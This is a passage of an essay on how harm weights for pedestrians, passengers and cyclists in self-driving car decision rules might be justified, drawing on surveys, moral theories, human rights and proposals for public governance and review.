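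### Choosing victims in advance

John Harris, a moral philosopher, called it "outrageous in the extreme" that citizens or companies might decide by preference whom cars spare and whom they condemn to death. He also cited an 1884 English case in which shipwrecked sailors killed and ate their cabin boy to survive. The court rejected necessity as a defence to murder.

In *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) reply that the sailors made a single decision in an emergency, whereas regulators make general rules for situations that will recur. If regulators refuse to make a rule, they could be letting people die whom the car could have saved.

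Equal weights also determine in advance who gets hurt, and so does a rule that the car should always brake in its lane. Harris's objection is therefore mainly to programming cars for such situations at all. It is stronger against weights that single out recognisable people, such as the old or riders with helmets. Almost anyone may be a pedestrian, so people can at least ask beforehand whether they would accept the risk created by a weight for pedestrians.

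Planning ahead does take away one excuse. In a classic example from German criminal law, two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that can carry only one, and one pushes the other off. This is not justified under the law, but the survivor may be excused because it would be too much to demand that he give up his life. On the conservative view that Paulo and colleagues describe, this excuse is available only if the person whose life is in danger makes the decision. An engineer setting weights in an office is in no danger, so she cannot use this excuse and needs a justification.

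### Reasons for giving some people more weight

Pedestrians' greater vulnerability is the most obvious reason to give them more weight, but it doesn't justify extra weight once the harm figures include fragility, because a broken leg is as bad for a passenger as for a pedestrian. The remaining reason is fairness, since other people create the danger pedestrians face, and pedestrians can't buy a steel body to protect themselves from it.

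Appealing to responsibility may mean claiming that careless people deserve to suffer more harm. This is a poor basis for a weight, because it makes serious injury the penalty for failing to look, and a car can hardly tell a careless pedestrian from one who is ill or has been pushed. A better version is that when someone must be harmed, those who created the danger or benefited from it have a weaker complaint. Savulescu and colleagues note that contractualists can appeal directly to what people deserve, while utilitarians care about responsibility only for its consequences, such as better behaviour in future.

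Responsibility can also count for or against giving pedestrians more weight than passengers. Passengers benefit from putting a heavy machine on the road, but a pedestrian who steps out without looking turns a safe journey into an emergency. In her case the two considerations partly cancel out, which suggests a weight close to 1. A higher weight is easier to defend for someone crossing on a green light, because only the first consideration applies. Even then it should probably be modest, because a taxi passenger chose the ride but not how the car drives, and a child in the back seat may have chosen neither.

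The argument for favouring passengers is that the car acts on their behalf. In 2020 Evans and colleagues suggested that a passenger may expect the car to show special concern for her and her family, much as she would if she were driving. They treat this as one consideration among several, so it doesn't entitle her to protection regardless of the harm to others.

Most people would accept that a driver may refuse to die for a stranger, but that doesn't mean she may push the danger onto someone else. A driver who brakes in her lane instead of steering into a barrier is refusing to sacrifice herself, while one who swerves onto the pavement to escape an oncoming lorry is endangering a bystander to protect herself. A weighted sum gives the two cases the same score if the harm figures are the same. Partiality is therefore a better argument for limiting what the car may do to its own passengers than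 for giving everyone outside a lower weight, which European law would not allow anyway.

There is also a commercial argument for lowering the pedestrian weight. In an earlier survey that Savulescu and colleagues discuss, 76 per cent of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. But on a scale from 1 to 100, their willingness to buy was 50 for a car that protected them and their families and 19 for one that would sacrifice them. If automated cars prevent many crashes, a weight that puts buyers off could lead to more deaths. Savulescu and colleagues propose that governments solve this with incentives or compulsion. If a regulator instead lowers the pedestrian weight to help sales, it should say so, because popularity with buyers doesn't strengthen the passengers' moral claim.

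### What public opinion can justify

Evans and colleagues say a valence brings in other morally relevant factors when physical harm alone would give an unacceptable answer. They deny that it measures how popular someone is. But the same passage lists age groups and genders among the criteria that could set a valence, and public attitudes toward these groups can easily be prejudiced.

One way to tell the difference is to check whether the weight fits the reason given for it. Suppose pedestrians get a weight of 2 because they gain nothing from the car's journey and endanger hardly anyone. Cyclists gain nothing from it either, and they endanger others only a little more. If the public still wants cyclists to have a weight of 0.8, that is probably because many people dislike cyclists. The designers should reject the 0.8 or ask for a better reason.

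Harris considers opinion surveys of this kind useless because majorities can be wrong. Paulo and colleagues answer that philosophers can be wrong too, and that research has not found philosophers' intuitions less sensitive to the order and wording of cases than other people's. They accept that some majorities should not count. For example, if 70 per cent of a population is old and votes to save the old, the result mostly reflects the voters' ages.

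Public support can help make a weight legitimate, but it does less to show that the weight is correct. People who have to live with a rule should have some part in making it, and Savulescu and colleagues treat agreement with public preferences as one reason in a policy's favour. They first discard answers that depend on mood or wording, or that come from an unrepresentative group, and then compare the remaining preferences with several moral theories. A preference for saving women fails because Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and contractualism all reject it, while a preference for saving more people passes because utilitarianism and contractualism support it and the public strongly agrees.

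*Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Paulo and Kirchmair, 2025) builds on this procedure. Its method, described earlier, counts support from public preferences and moral theories and uses human rights to break ties. According to Hölzer, Paulo and Kirchmair choose human rights because these rights express values that countries have agreed on after long struggles. Where the survey data come from one region, they would use that region's human rights law.

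The method gives only a rough answer for a pedestrian weight. Surveys that allow equal treatment favour a weight of 1, as do utilitarianism and the simplified contract. Surveys that force a choice lean slightly towards pedestrians, and the argument from responsibility supports giving extra weight to those who cross lawfully. Human rights don't clearly forbid distinctions between pedestrians and passengers. A weight of 1 therefore has the most support, but 1.5 remains possible, and the method has no standard for how much support would justify using 1.5.

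Hölzer criticises the method for adding opinion and theory together instead of letting each correct the other. This is a serious weakness for calibration, because theory might outweigh a panel's bad answer without anyone asking the panel to reconsider it. He also doubts that human rights are an independent source. If the right to equality rests on the same idea as the Kantian ban on personal distinctions, using it as a tie-breaker counts that idea twice. The answer might still be right, but it would have less support than it appears to.

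### Who should set and revise the weights

A car can't take responsibility for its weights. Evans and colleagues assign that responsibility to the people who design, make and deploy it. But manufacturers shouldn't set the weights alone, because they have a reason to favor passengers, who are their customers, over pedestrians. Letting each owner choose would be worse. Savulescu and colleagues expect that owners would program their cars to save themselves, their families and people like them.

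They propose collecting public views first, through large surveys and, where feasible, citizens' juries. A smaller group that includes policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, technical experts and lay people then drafts a policy, which enters the ordinary democratic process. This approach could suit calibration well. A jury could judge the scenarios, the smaller group could check the harm figures and question any strange weights, and a regulator answerable to parliament could approve the result.

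A referendum would be too blunt a way to set the weights. It could establish that pedestrians come first, but not whether their weight should be 1.1 or 4. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu also find, in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, that referendums often fail to capture the reasoning behind people's preferences.

The regulator should publish the weights together with the classes, the decision rule, the harm model, the scenarios, the desired outcomes and how many people disagreed. Anyone who stands to lose could then challenge the particular judgment responsible. Savulescu and colleagues also call for an "ethical audit", which would collect the decisions cars make on the road and check whether those decisions make moral sense. An audit might find, for example, that pedestrians with a weight of 2 still fare worse at night because the sensors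 miss them.

Gros and colleagues plan to revise their ethical goal function through what they call a Socio-Technological Feedback Loop. It has four linked parts:

- governance, which keeps the rules within legal and moral limits
- design, which turns public preferences into rules for the vehicle
- development, which builds and verifies the system
- operation, which adapts it to local conditions and reports what happens in use

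Gros and colleagues' next step is to show people simulated decisions and the reasons for them, such as which attributes took priority. If participants keep rejecting decisions that depend on blame, for instance, the team might change how the function handles blame or add something it left out. This comes closer to reflective equilibrium than a single survey does, because people react to the consequences of their earlier answers. But it doesn't settle whose reactions should count. Agreement among the Dutch participants was low, and the team leaves open whose preferences should guide the vehicle when people disagree.

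The loop could also become circular over time. After ten years with cars that favour passengers, people may approve of the arrangement only because they are used to it. Some changes of opinion are reasonable, though. Paulo and colleagues expect that different rules may suit roads on which nearly every car drives itself. Reviewers should therefore check whether anything besides the approval rating has changed, such as the injury data, the law or the number of people who use automated cars. Regular review dates would also help, because a review held straight after a notorious crash would probably produce a weight fitted to that crash.

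### Evans's change of direction

Evans, speaking only for herself, now wants the field to move beyond both crash dilemmas and public acceptability. In her 2025 talk, she describes a newer approach, dating from about 2022, that judges automated vehicles by their effects on society, people's rights and trust. It covers the vehicle's whole life, including design, development and everyday use.

This removes much of the authority that calibration was supposed to get from surveys. Under the older approach, a weight that matched public preferences had passed the main test, but under the newer one it could match them perfectly and still fail because it made some people's rights less secure. Her own team had raised the problem in 2020, when Evans and colleagues asked what designers should do if the data behind the valences threatened civic or human rights, but they gave no answer. Putting rights first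 would mean excluding some classes and outcomes before collecting opinions about the rest.

Weights are still necessary under her advice. She says that the ethics of automated vehicles isn't *just* about critical situations, and a planner that trades a cyclist's space against a passenger's time needs some number for the exchange. But her advice does make the weights in the ordinary-driving score more important than those for unavoidable crashes.

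Calibrated weights should also be judged by their effects across the whole system of vehicles, as well as in each car. The University of Twente's *UT philosophers Adam Henschke and Chirag Arora publish new article* summarises a similar argument. A small preference for passengers might look harmless in a single encounter. But in a city where richer people ride in automated cars and poorer people walk, it would shift risk from the rich to the poor thousands of times a day, and no benchmark scenario with one car and one pedestrian would reveal this.
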